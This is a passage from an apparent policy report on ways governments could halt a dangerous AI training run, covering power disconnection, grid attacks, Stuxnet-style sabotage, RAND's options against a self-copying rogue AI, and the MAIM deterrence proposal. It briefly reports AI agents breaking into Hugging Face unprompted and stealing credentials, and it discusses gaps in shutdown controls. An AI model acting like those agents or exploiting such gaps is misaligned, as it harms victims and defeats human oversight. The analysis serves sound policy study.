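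Sanctions could stop a run on rented chips within days, but a developer with its own chips and a domestic bank could probably finish its current run and several more. A halt would be hard to verify, because banks can confirm that payments have stopped but not that the computation has. A government can lift sanctions quickly and the checkpoints would survive, but Iran's experience suggests that suppliers and investors could take a year or more to return, or never return. Collateral harm is small when the target is a start-up and large when it is a major bank or a company whose models many businesses use. The risk of escalation is high with China, which restricted American companies even in response to a Pentagon list.

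## Power cuts: Ukraine, Caracas and the disconnection of data centres

Sanctions seldom affect the utility that powers a developer in its own country, but that country's government could order the utility to disconnect the data centre. A rival state has no such authority, so it would have to attack the grid. Both methods may affect the chips in the same way, but their wider consequences are very different. A lawful disconnection can be limited to one site, and the developer can challenge it in court. An attack is likely to cut off homes and hospitals too, and the country attacked may treat it as an act of war.

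### Rules for cutting off large users

When demand for electricity is about to exceed supply, grid operators already tell utilities to disconnect some customers so that the whole grid doesn't fail. The industry calls this "firm load shed" because it affects customers who normally have a guaranteed supply.

Texas made data centres a specific part of this system in June 2025 through Senate Bill 6, which requires them and other large, non-critical users to accept cuts during a firm load shed, the trade publication Utility Dive reported. The requirement applies to users that connect to the high-voltage transmission network after 31 December 2025, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, so data centres that were already running are exempt. Utilities must also install the equipment needed to make the cuts, according to the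 law firm Pillsbury.

The law also created a voluntary scheme in which users of at least 75 megawatts can agree to reduce their demand or switch to backup generators when asked. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 75 megawatts is enough for about 54,000 chips, so the scheme could include sites that train large models. Participants would get at least 24 hours' notice (Mondaq, *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*), which is plenty of time to save a checkpoint.

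Senate Bill 6 is meant to protect the grid and allows power cuts only during an electricity shortage, so it would give an official no authority over a dangerous AI run when Texas had power to spare. The cuts would also end with the shortage, whatever the model was doing. And a data centre that switches to its own generators relieves the grid as the bill intends, even if it keeps training at full speed.

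The law could still make a future AI shutdown easier. Texas utilities will have the equipment and procedures to disconnect a large data centre, and legislators could later let an AI regulator use them. The regulator would have to identify the data centre, because a utility can measure how much power a site uses but not whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Utilities can ask customers what the power is for, and Hydro-Québec, for example, has separate connection terms for cryptocurrency mining. A similar category for AI training would depend on honest declarations or inspections.

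### A British proposal for AI emergencies

British legislators have come closer to writing a disconnection law for AI. In *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed letting a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system in one, as a last resort. Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent members supported the amendment. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

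Under Sobel's text, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in important computer networks, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk. The system would also have to be available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. A model still in training would therefore not trigger the power, even if its test results were alarming. But if another system triggered it, an order to close the whole data centre would also stop any training there.

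The amendment gives more attention to restarting than the American AI Kill Switch Act does. Before reopening, the data centre would have to report what went wrong and take steps to prevent a repeat. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. If officials closed premises or turned off systems themselves because an operator had broken the rules, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation. Operators would also have to hold regular emergency exercises, which would help show in advance whether the shutdown worked.

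The British government opposed the idea of an AI "kill switch" in September 2026. Its Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that the switch would do little to protect Britain from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

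That objection is strong for a model trained abroad, as most leading models are, but it doesn't apply to a dangerous run inside Britain, which a British power cut could reach. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), in October the government proposed its own clause, which would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. The bill was due for a major vote on 24 November (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*).

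### Backup and on-site power

Data centre operators plan for occasional grid failures. When the grid fails, batteries immediately take over and power the computers until generators start. The generators can run for as long as they have fuel, and operators commonly store enough diesel for a day or more.

Diesel is a poor long-term substitute for the grid at this scale. A run on 100,000 chips needs about 140 megawatts, or 3.4 million kilowatt-hours a day. At roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, generators would burn about 840,000 litres a day, enough to fill 28 large tanker lorries. A developer defying its own government would have trouble arranging those deliveries for long, so backup generators would probably delay a lawful halt by days rather than months.

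On-site power stations are a bigger obstacle. Connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years, so some developers install gas turbines instead. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran much of its first large data centre in Memphis on turbines. Disconnecting such a site from the grid might have little effect on a run, so the government would also have to shut off the gas or send someone to turn off the turbines.

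Developers don't always pay for full protection against outages, however. Power failures interrupted Reflection's run despite whatever backup it had. An outage like that would be a serious failure for a company serving customers, but a training run can resume from its latest checkpoint, so accepting an occasional outage may be cheaper than buying enough generators to back up every chip.

If a developer is willing to obey, a government order to stop is quicker than a power cut and lets the developer shut down in an orderly way. Disconnection is most useful against a developer that refuses, because a utility can cut off a site without the developer's cooperation.

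### What sudden disconnection does to the grid

Supply and demand on a grid have to match from moment to moment. If a very large user disconnects without warning, power stations briefly produce too much, and the grid's frequency and voltage rise. A large enough rise can damage equipment or cause further failures.

This happened by accident in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, after a fault on a transmission line, data centres using about 1,500 megawatts switched to their backup systems almost at once. Their own protective systems, rather than the utility, disconnected them from the grid. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* gives the number of sites as 60.

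The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, reviewed the event in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. The frequency rose from its normal 60 cycles a second to 60.047 and settled within about four minutes. Voltage peaked at 7% above its nominal level, and operators had to bring it down. Neither reached a level that endangered the grid, but NERC was more concerned about what would happen as data centres grew.

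On 22 July 2026, after another line failed, about 3,800 megawatts of data-centre demand disconnected from the Virginia grid in two waves. It was the largest such event that PJM, the region's grid operator, had experienced, and two and a half times the size of the one in 2024. PJM's total demand fell by nearly 4%. Its operators reduced generation and restored the balance within nine minutes, while the standards allow 30, and the event did not significantly harm the grid's reliability.

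Federal regulators had ordered NERC six days earlier to write binding standards for data centres and similar users. The first are due by the end of 2026, but rules on staying connected through minor disturbances will come in 2027, according to Utility Dive. Those rules should make accidental disconnections rarer, but they wouldn't stop a government from disconnecting a data centre on purpose.

Cutting power to a single run seems to pose little danger to the grid. Losing 140 megawatts would be less than a tenth of the 2024 event, which the grid absorbed easily. Losing a one-gigawatt site would be two-thirds of that event, and disconnecting every large data centre in a region at once could be much worse than anything operators have dealt with. A government acting lawfully can avoid most of this risk by warning the grid operator and reducing the supply in stages. It would need to take the same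 care when restoring power, because NERC warns that large users returning all at once can also destabilise the grid.

In Virginia in 2024, about 1,260 megawatts of demand stayed off the grid for hours, but the data centres were on backup power, so their computers presumably kept working. A training run could likewise continue normally after a utility's meter shows that the site has stopped drawing power from the grid, so an inspector would also have to check the generators.

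### The blackouts in Ukraine

Hackers working for a state have blacked out parts of another country at least twice. On 23 December 2015 about 225,000 customers in western and central Ukraine lost power for up to six hours. On 17 December 2016 part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour. The United States later charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of cyberattacks that included both.

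Both blackouts were short, but the power companies took longer to recover. After the first, they had to run parts of their networks by hand for weeks because they could no longer rely on their computer systems. The length of each outage depended on how quickly Ukrainian engineers could restore power, since the attackers did nothing to help.

Neither blackout would necessarily have interrupted a training run, because a data centre with ordinary backup could have run on its generators through six hours without grid power. Even one without backup could have resumed from a checkpoint that evening and lost less than a day. To stop a run for months, a state would have to keep the power off for that long, and the Ukrainian cases provide no evidence that hackers can do that.

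*Layered Ambiguity*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that Russian military hackers timed a disruption of Ukraine's power supply to coincide with missile strikes in 2022. It's hard to say how much hacking adds when a country is already bombing the grid. The same problem arose in Venezuela.

### Caracas, 3 January 2026

On 3 January 2026, American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Parts of the city lost power during the raid. President Trump attributed the outage to "a certain expertise that we have." General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Cyber Command and Space Command had contributed to the operation by "layering different effects."

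Unnamed officials later told The New York Times that American hackers had cut the power in Caracas and were able to restore it within a few minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*. Most residents lost power only briefly, but some neighbourhoods near the military base where Maduro was captured had none for up to 36 hours.

However, videos and photographs show bullet holes, destroyed equipment and fires at three substations, which pass electricity from the main grid to local districts. Experts who reviewed the images for CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* concluded that this damage could explain the outages without any hacking. Patrick Miller, who runs a grid-security company, asked why anyone planning to shoot up the substations would also need a cyberattack. Airwars (2026), a group that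 tracks civilian harm in war, reproduces a statement from the state power company, Corpoelec, listing dozens of areas still without electricity the next day.

Other details suggest hacking. Gary Barlet, a former US Air Force cyber officer, told Axios (*Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout*) that the lights went out immediately, without the flickering typical of Venezuela's ordinary blackouts. Several affected substations had power again within two hours, and Barlet thought this would have taken longer if the Americans had bombed them.

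It's unclear how much of Caracas lost power. Trump said the lights were largely off, but Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan engineer and digital-rights advocate, told CyberScoop that her colleagues in the country had not seen a widespread blackout. A few areas lost power for minutes, and others for a couple of hours.

The best explanation for these accounts is that a cyberattack caused brief outages and weapons caused the longer ones. Several of CyberScoop's experts thought something like this was possible. But Cyber Command has not confirmed that it cut the power, and Corpoelec may lack the records to prove what happened. RUSI adds that Venezuela's grid had been failing for years, which makes a deliberate cut hard to distinguish from an ordinary breakdown.

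The main uncertainty about reversibility is who turned the power back on. If the officials' account is right, Caracas is the only publicly reported case in which a state blacked out part of a foreign city and then restored the power within minutes. But the claim comes from anonymous officials on the side that carried out the raid, and Venezuelan engineers could have restored some of the supply themselves.

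The table below gives the public figures for the major cases. It includes Venezuela's 2019 blackout, which Maduro also blamed on American hackers, though most experts attributed it to a fire and years of neglect.

| Blackout | Extent | Duration | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers | Up to six hours | Cyberattack |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Part of the city | About an hour | Cyberattack |
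| Venezuela, March 2019 | 18 to 23 states | Days | Fire and poor maintenance |
| Caracas, January 2026 | Disputed | Minutes to 36 hours | Physical attack, perhaps with hacking |

In Caracas, the outages that hacking might explain lasted minutes, which a data centre's batteries and generators are designed to cover. The districts that waited 36 hours for power were near substations that American forces had apparently damaged with weapons. A training run there might have stopped when its generators ran out of fuel, but the cause would have been a physical attack.

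### Shutting down a whole region, or more

A government might consider a much wider shutdown if it thought a dangerous AI system had already spread. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) asked whether the United States could act alone and at short notice to stop a system that had copied itself around the world and threatened humanity. He did not study cutting power to data centres, because he wanted measures with global reach.

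The most drastic option was to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power lines across a wide area. This is hardly a nonkinetic option, but it shows how quickly the harm grows when a shutdown can't be confined to known buildings. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Ordinary walls would protect many computers, and Vermeer thought that large data centres might be especially well shielded. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and respond with their own weapons.

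A pulse could also harm people more than the AI. Vermeer points out that people would need electricity and communications to deal with whatever survived, so a pulse would make sense only if it hurt the AI more. He concludes that governments are extremely unlikely to meet all the conditions for using one successfully.

Vermeer was also doubtful about shutting down the internet. It has so many alternative routes, controlled by so many companies and governments, that one country probably couldn't shut it down quickly. Trying would disrupt banks, emergency services and hospitals. A shutdown would also do little to stop an ordinary training run, because the chips in a data centre communicate over its internal network.

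Vermeer suggests that if a government can identify the target, it might instead cut power to a cluster of data centres or a region. He mentions this only in passing and doesn't test it, but the idea is sensible, because a training run occupies a limited number of known buildings and can be stopped without shutting down a continent. Once the model has spread to other machines, cutting off those buildings would no longer be enough. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) similarly says "there's no single plug to pull" for powerful systems that run on many computers.

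Vermeer's main practical recommendation is to plan with other countries before a crisis, so that each can act locally. A local shutdown would still cause some harm, but far less than a global one.

### Civilian harm and the law of war

Long blackouts kill people. According to RUSI, reports from Venezuela in 2019 attributed 26 deaths, including six children's, to the blackout as hospitals struggled to keep life-saving equipment running. Water pumps, phones and traffic signals also need electricity. The number of deaths depends heavily on how long the power is off and how many hospitals have working generators, so a brief outage in a rich city might kill nobody. An attacker can't be sure of that in advance, especially on a badly maintained grid where one failure can lead to another.

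Data centres are often better protected from power cuts than the people living around them. A blackout that outlasted a data centre's generators would therefore probably hurt many households and small clinics well before it stopped the training run. This is the strongest practical objection to attacking a regional grid to cut power to one building.

The law of war applies during armed conflict and forbids attacks on civilian objects. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a power station or data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and disabling it would bring a definite military advantage. Even then, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with that advantage. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it accepts these basic principles.

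Power grids are legally difficult targets because soldiers and civilians use the same supply. Corpoelec accused the United States of violating the Geneva Conventions by intentionally depriving Venezuelans of essential services, but no court has ruled on the claim. In a comparable case, the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants in March 2024 for two Russian commanders over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity system. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive, even where an installation might have been a lawful target.

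It's less clear how these rules apply to a cyberattack that cuts power without breaking anything. The Red Cross considers disabling a system an attack, but some governments want a narrower definition requiring physical damage. Lawyers would also disagree about the target. A data centre training a model for an army could be a military objective, but one training a commercial model probably isn't, even if a rival state believes the model could become catastrophic. The legal test weighs civilian harm against a concrete military advantage, and preventing a feared disaster from an unfinished model doesn't fit that test well.

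In peacetime a state would have even less legal justification. The United Nations Charter forbids force against another country except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. A blackout that caused deaths could well count as force, and a state would struggle to argue that a training run was an armed attack. Some strategists nevertheless want rival states to be able to threaten the power supply of each other's AI data centres.

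### Judged on the five tests

A lawful disconnection could stop an unprotected run immediately, but backup generators might delay the halt by days and an on-site power station could prevent it. No American or British law yet lets officials cut power to a run merely because the model is dangerous. The halt would be easy to verify with inspectors on site, but not from the electricity meter alone. It would be highly reversible, since the utility could reconnect the site and the developer could resume from a checkpoint. If the grid operator had time to prepare, collateral harm would fall mostly on other users of the data centre. The risk of escalation would be low, because the developer's main recourse would be a lawsuit.

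An attack on another country's grid can take effect within seconds, but retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CyberScoop that finding the cyber targets for Caracas probably took months. The attacker would have trouble confirming that the training run had stopped, since the data centre might still be running on its generators. The known cyber blackouts ended within hours, and a run could recover from one. Physical damage takes longer to repair, and the attacker may not be able to undo the effects of its attack. A long blackout would cause severe collateral harm. Neither Ukraine nor Venezuela was able to respond in kind to a much stronger attacker, so their restraint is a poor guide to how China or the United States would react. The risk of escalation between nuclear powers would be very high.

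## Stuxnet and the record of cyber sabotage

Cyber sabotage can target the equipment inside one building, while an attack on the grid also affects everyone else who shares the data centre's supply. The fullest public record of cyber sabotage comes from Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. The United States and Israel reportedly spent years breaking machines there with a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Security researchers discovered the worm in 2010 and named it Stuxnet. Neither government has officially admitted responsibility, so much of the story depends on anonymous officials. But international inspectors were counting Iran's machines throughout, so outsiders can check some of the claims.

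### Years of preparation to buy some time

Iran's Natanz plant enriches uranium in centrifuges, cylinders that spin at supersonic speed to concentrate the form of uranium used in power stations and bombs. Iran said it wanted fuel for electricity, but Western governments feared it wanted a weapon.

*Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) dates the operation to 2006. President George W. Bush had few good options. European allies disagreed about sanctions, military planners expected uncertain results from bombing, and years of slipping faulty parts into Iran's supplies had achieved little. One participant said the goal was to "throw a little sand in the gears" and gain time. The Americans also wanted to dissuade Israel from bombing Natanz, so they involved the Israelis in every part of the programme to convince them it was working.

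The attack took years to prepare. Dutch intelligence recruited an engineer with business in Iran as early as 2005, according to an investigation by the newspaper De Volkskrant, summarised by SecurityWeek. American and Israeli agencies then studied the plant for months and tested the worm on the same type of centrifuge. The first attacks, in 2008, were small, and no large-scale destruction had occurred by the time Bush left office in January 2009. One of De Volkskrant's sources said development cost $1 billion to $2 billion, though two prominent security researchers doubted the figure.

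The main loss came later. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) concluded in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, after installations had peaked at 8,692. They based this on quarterly reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. The officials Sanger cited said instead that Iran lost almost 1,000 of the 5,000 machines then spinning, in the summer of 2010. The inspectors' reports are the better guide to the date. They also fit a statement by the head of Iran's atomic agency in November 2010 that a virus had reached the country's nuclear sites more than a year earlier.

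Iran caused some of the disruption itself. Managers at Natanz didn't know why centrifuges were failing, blamed bad parts or incompetence, and fired people. When a few broke, managers shut down whole groups of 164 to look for faults.

### Two readings of the same inspections

The Obama administration estimated internally that the attacks set Iran back 18 months to two years. The security company Kaspersky suggested five years or more, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* Other analysts, using the same inspection reports, found no setback.

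Those who think Stuxnet delayed Iran's program point mainly to centrifuge losses. In one section of the plant, 12 of the 18 groups of centrifuges were enriching uranium in June 2009, but only six were in November. By February 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18, and six were still out of use that August. Up to 10% of centrifuges of this type break each year, which would be about 870 machines in a plant this size. The plant therefore lost roughly as many machines in a few months around the end of 2009 as it would normally lose in a year. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet was a reasonable but unproven explanation, because poor manufacturing could also have caused a wave of failures.

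Sceptics of Stuxnet's impact point to Iran's uranium output. Jones (2011), in *What Cyber Attack?*, calculated that by February 2011 Iran was producing about 90 kilograms of low-enriched uranium a month, 60% more than in 2009. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of damage "circumstantial and inconclusive". Output had risen every year, including during the attacks, and she thought it "evident that there was no setback". The political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted in the Cato Institute's *Cyberwar Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*, accepted that there was some effect, but "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". Iran's stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

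Although output rose, it might have risen faster without the attacks, as Barzashka acknowledged. Albright and colleagues noted that the plant was producing far less than its design allowed, and that for much of 2010 it used more raw uranium per kilogram of product, which suggests that the machines were running badly. The number of installed machines also stopped growing. Jones counted about 8,000 in February 2011, fewer than at the peak 15 months earlier.

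The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reports that Albright and colleagues, in an update, accepted that the worm had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium but maintained that it had slowed the plant's expansion. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much the slowdown mattered.

Iran added about 5,700 centrifuges between early 2008 and November 2009, or about 260 a month, so the 1,000 it lost represented about four months of installation. A two-year delay would have to include much more time lost to idle machines, the search for the cause, dismissed staff and scarce materials. The scarcity of materials may have been important, since Albright's team thought Iran might be nearing the limit of how many such centrifuges it could build, according to Iran Times.

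The evidence seems to support a delay of several months to the plant's growth, but not the two years estimated by the government that ran the operation, which had reason to judge it favorably. Sanger himself said in GBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012) that nobody will ever know whether Iran would have built far better centrifuges without the sabotage.

### What Iran replaced, and what nobody could take back

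The attackers could not restore the centrifuges that Stuxnet wrecked, but Iran could replace them. Hundreds of new machines soon arrived at Natanz even though sanctions barred Iran from buying nuclear equipment abroad, according to Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011). The sabotage slowed further enrichment but left the uranium Iran had already enriched unharmed, much as a chip failure slows a training run but leaves its saved checkpoint intact.

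Iran's enrichment programme continued long after Stuxnet. By October 2022 Iran had installed 4,000 advanced centrifuges at its sites, according to NTI's *Natanz Enrichment Complex*. Whatever time the sabotage gained, Israel and the United States still wanted to stop the Natanz plant, and they bombed it in June 2025.

The code escaped in 2010, when a programming error let it spread from an engineer's computer to the internet. Farwell and Rohozinski (2011), in *Stuxnet and the Future of Cyber War*, put the number of infected computers above 60,000, more than half of them in Iran and the rest in many other countries. According to Sanger, President Obama asked whether it could do damage outside the plant and got hedged answers. There is no public evidence that it physically destroyed equipment anywhere else. Antidotes soon became available, and the worm was due to stop spreading in June 2012.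 Its makers had evidently thought ahead about how to limit it, but they could not recall the copies that researchers and other governments now had.

Those copies alarmed Albright and colleagues, who warned that hostile states might feel justified in attacking American facilities, perhaps with a modified version of Stuxnet. After the exposure, Obama ordered the attacks to continue, and newer versions hit Natanz within weeks. In the longer term, though, Iran knew what to look for. It created a military cyber unit and, as Barzashka argues, guarded its nuclear sites more carefully, which made another such attack harder.

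Barzashka concluded that Stuxnet may have been a net benefit to Iran, partly because it led to better defences and partly because the world believed in a major setback and left the programme "to progress quietly." The argument about defences is convincing, but the second is less so, since Western governments increased their pressure over the next two years, including by cutting Iranian banks off from SWIFT.

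### How far Iran's later attacks were a reply

In June 2012 Sanger found little evidence that Iran had begun to retaliate. That August a cyberattack erased data on tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Between 2011 and 2013, attackers also repeatedly overloaded the websites of American banks. American officials blamed Iran for both, and in 2016 prosecutors charged seven Iranians over the attacks on the banks.

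The evidence that Iran carried out the attacks is stronger than the evidence that it did so in response to Stuxnet. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) describes a common view among strategists that Stuxnet pushed Iran to build up the cyber forces that made its later operations possible. A National Security Agency document from April 2013, which The Intercept published two years later, described the bank attacks as retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector, but it linked the Aramco attack to a similar data-wiping attack on Iran's own oil industry in April 2012. New sanctions on its oil and banks gave Iran another grievance. Stuxnet was probably one grievance among several, and nobody outside the Iranian government can say how much it mattered.

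These attacks harmed companies that had no part in the sabotage, but neither side went to war in response. Later exchanges also stopped short of war. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, the United States launched a cyberattack on a Revolutionary Guard database used to plan attacks on tankers, according to USIP's *The Invisible U.S.-Iran Cyber War*. Aanonsen connects this kind of choice to a suggestion by the scholars Jason Healey and Robert Jervis that a cyber operation can sometimes relieve the pressure for a military response.

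### Incident counts, surveys and war games

The wider record of cyber incidents also looks calm. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness counted 110 incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011, involving only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals. Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen later counted 272 operations from 2000 to 2016. Only 11 of these, or 4%, seemed to have won even a temporary political concession. Both datasets include only incidents that became public. Many of those were espionage, and very few resemble the destruction of equipment at a site a government considered vital.

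Surveys can test reactions to hypothetical attacks. The Monkey Cage (2018) describes an experiment in which 800 online respondents chose to limit escalation only about 43% of the time. A follow-up survey suggested that this restraint depended on whether the states involved were democracies. Officials in a crisis may also decide differently from online respondents.

*Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) used respondents closer to military decision-making, cadets at the US Military Academy. The study varied whether an attack used a method the attacker could deny, such as a cyber operation or a proxy group. The cadets were more willing to escalate after deniable attacks, but they chose milder responses. Secrecy might therefore make the response to sabotage milder without preventing one.

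War games add discussion and time pressure, which surveys mostly lack. In the war game described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), 580 players in 115 teams acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally powerful rival. Some teams had a secret way into the rival's nuclear command network, some were told that their own network was vulnerable, some had both conditions, and some had neither. Teams that could hack their rival took more risks, becoming overconfident and more inclined to attack its nuclear forces. Fear of being hacked did not push teams to use nuclear weapons first, but vulnerable teams created a different danger by handing launch authority to lower commanders or automated systems.

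This result should worry a government planning sabotage, because it puts much of the danger on the attacker's side. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* adds that the risk depends on how networks are built. Concentrating command in a few points can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, and entangled networks can cause unintended escalation. A data centre that also served a rival's military command would be a particularly bad target.

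Threats may prevent some attacks. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports on 394 games with 1,090 players, who picked an action, heard the other players' threats, and could then change their minds. Players were as likely to abandon a planned cyber attack as a planned conventional one. But they made threats much less often when the danger was a cyber attack, apparently because they regarded hacking as inevitable. Threats to respond with a cyber attack worked less well than threats to use nuclear weapons.

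### Whether the calm will last

This evidence has a selection problem like the one in the sanctions record. Lindsay argues that cyber attacks are most attractive when deterrence already works, and that they slightly strengthen powerful states against weaker ones. Iran, like Ukraine and Venezuela, could not retaliate with comparable force, so its restraint is weak evidence of how a state would respond to an attack by an equally powerful one.

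Lennart Maschmeyer, another scholar of cyber conflict, thinks cyber operations are inherently limited because one that gains in speed, intensity or control tends to lose some of the other two. Most are therefore too slow, too weak or too unreliable to be of much use. Healey accepts that the trade-off exists but thinks operations have stayed mild "only because states haven't been willing to play for higher stakes", as Aanonsen quotes him. A state that feared for its survival might accept more risk, whether as attacker or victim.

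Healey is right that there are almost no past cases of this sort. The next one might not escalate, but a government couldn't safely infer from 272 mostly minor incidents that a major power would tolerate losing a project it considered essential to its security.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026), a paper for RAND, gives three practical reasons why cyber operations have rarely had broad, lasting effects: attackers struggled to predict what their operations would do, secrecy rules hindered them, and there were too few experts to mount sophisticated attacks at scale. Natanz shows some of these limits, since even a well-funded programme backed by two intelligence services took years. Sulmeyer expects AI agents to relieve mainly the shortage of experts, which he considers the most important constraint.

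The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face without human direction make that forecast easier to believe. But they stole credentials and data, which is easier than producing an intended physical effect in a closed plant. More automated expertise would not by itself give an attacker reliable knowledge of a secret facility or of what the attack had achieved.

*The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that cyber damage has been temporary because human attackers work slowly. It also argues that AI could let attackers strike faster than the victim can make repairs, so that a series of reversible effects would amount to a permanent one. The argument is mostly conceptual, and the lead authors work for security companies that sell AI products. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair faults, so AI might end up favoring either side.

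Bahrami and colleagues point out that Stuxnet did not have to destroy particular centrifuges on a particular day. Its makers could wait and try again, because Iran would be enriching uranium for years. A training run may finish in weeks, so sabotage that arrived a month late would have no effect on it.

### Judged on the five tests

Cyber sabotage is slow unless the attacker has prepared long beforehand. The operation against Natanz took about two years to cause its first damage, which is longer than most training runs. The results are also hard to verify. Analysts still disagree about the effect at Natanz even with inspectors' counts, and no inspectors report on AI data centres. The attacker cannot undo the damage, but the target can usually replace its equipment and carry on, with better defences and a grievance. Stuxnet infected tens of thousands of computers, but the collateral harm was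 apparently minor, with no known physical destruction outside Natanz. Cyber sabotage has led to only limited escalation so far, but mostly in conflicts where one side was much stronger, so the risk between major powers could be considerably higher than in these past cases.

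## The proposal to deter rival AI projects by threatening sabotage

The sabotage at Natanz was secret, so it could slow Iran's nuclear programme but couldn't deter Iran from pursuing it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want rival states to make the threat of sabotage known in advance, in the hope that nobody has to carry it out. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They predict that great powers will sabotage one another's most threatening AI projects anyway, and recommend turning that tendency into an orderly system of deterrence.

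### The argument, and one estimate of its odds

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state could put superhuman scientists to work on new weapons and might find a way around its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such a lead to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without humans and each generation designs the next. Rivals couldn't rely on the winner's promises, because nobody could enforce them. If the developer lost control of the system, its rivals and its own allies would also be in danger.

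The next premise is that rivals could sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance. Frontier training needs large, expensive data centres that are hard to hide, and intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology and prepare to disrupt it. The final premise is that both sides would know this. A state that expected its rivals to wreck its bid before it succeeded would have good reason not to make one.

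Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts a probability on each step. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China threatens:

- a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence
- a 60% chance that, expecting this, China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack
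- a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. These inputs are one researcher's judgement, and the result is sensitive to them. Adding ten percentage points to each raises it to 39%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 15%. The second step counts only attacks that happen, so on a strict reading the estimate, like the sanctions record, leaves out cases in which the threat alone works.

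### The ladder and the measures to keep it stable

The proposal sets out an escalation ladder of hostile acts: espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyberattack, physical attack and wider hostilities. A state would start low on the ladder. Each step up would show its growing alarm and give the target a chance to stop before the next one.

Several measures are meant to keep states near the bottom:

- Governments tell one another which AI activities would provoke a response, and keep talking as the technology changes.
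- They build large AI data centres away from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people.
- They learn to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves consumers.
- They avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals take the protection for a bid for dominance.
- They introduce inspections and other checks that both sides can trust.

The advice on protection is the hardest to accept, because a state that follows it would leave its most valuable technology partly exposed. Delaney points out that a government that favours MAIM should therefore not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. But security weak enough for a rival's intelligence service to breach might also let in criminals, and Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI away from criminals too.

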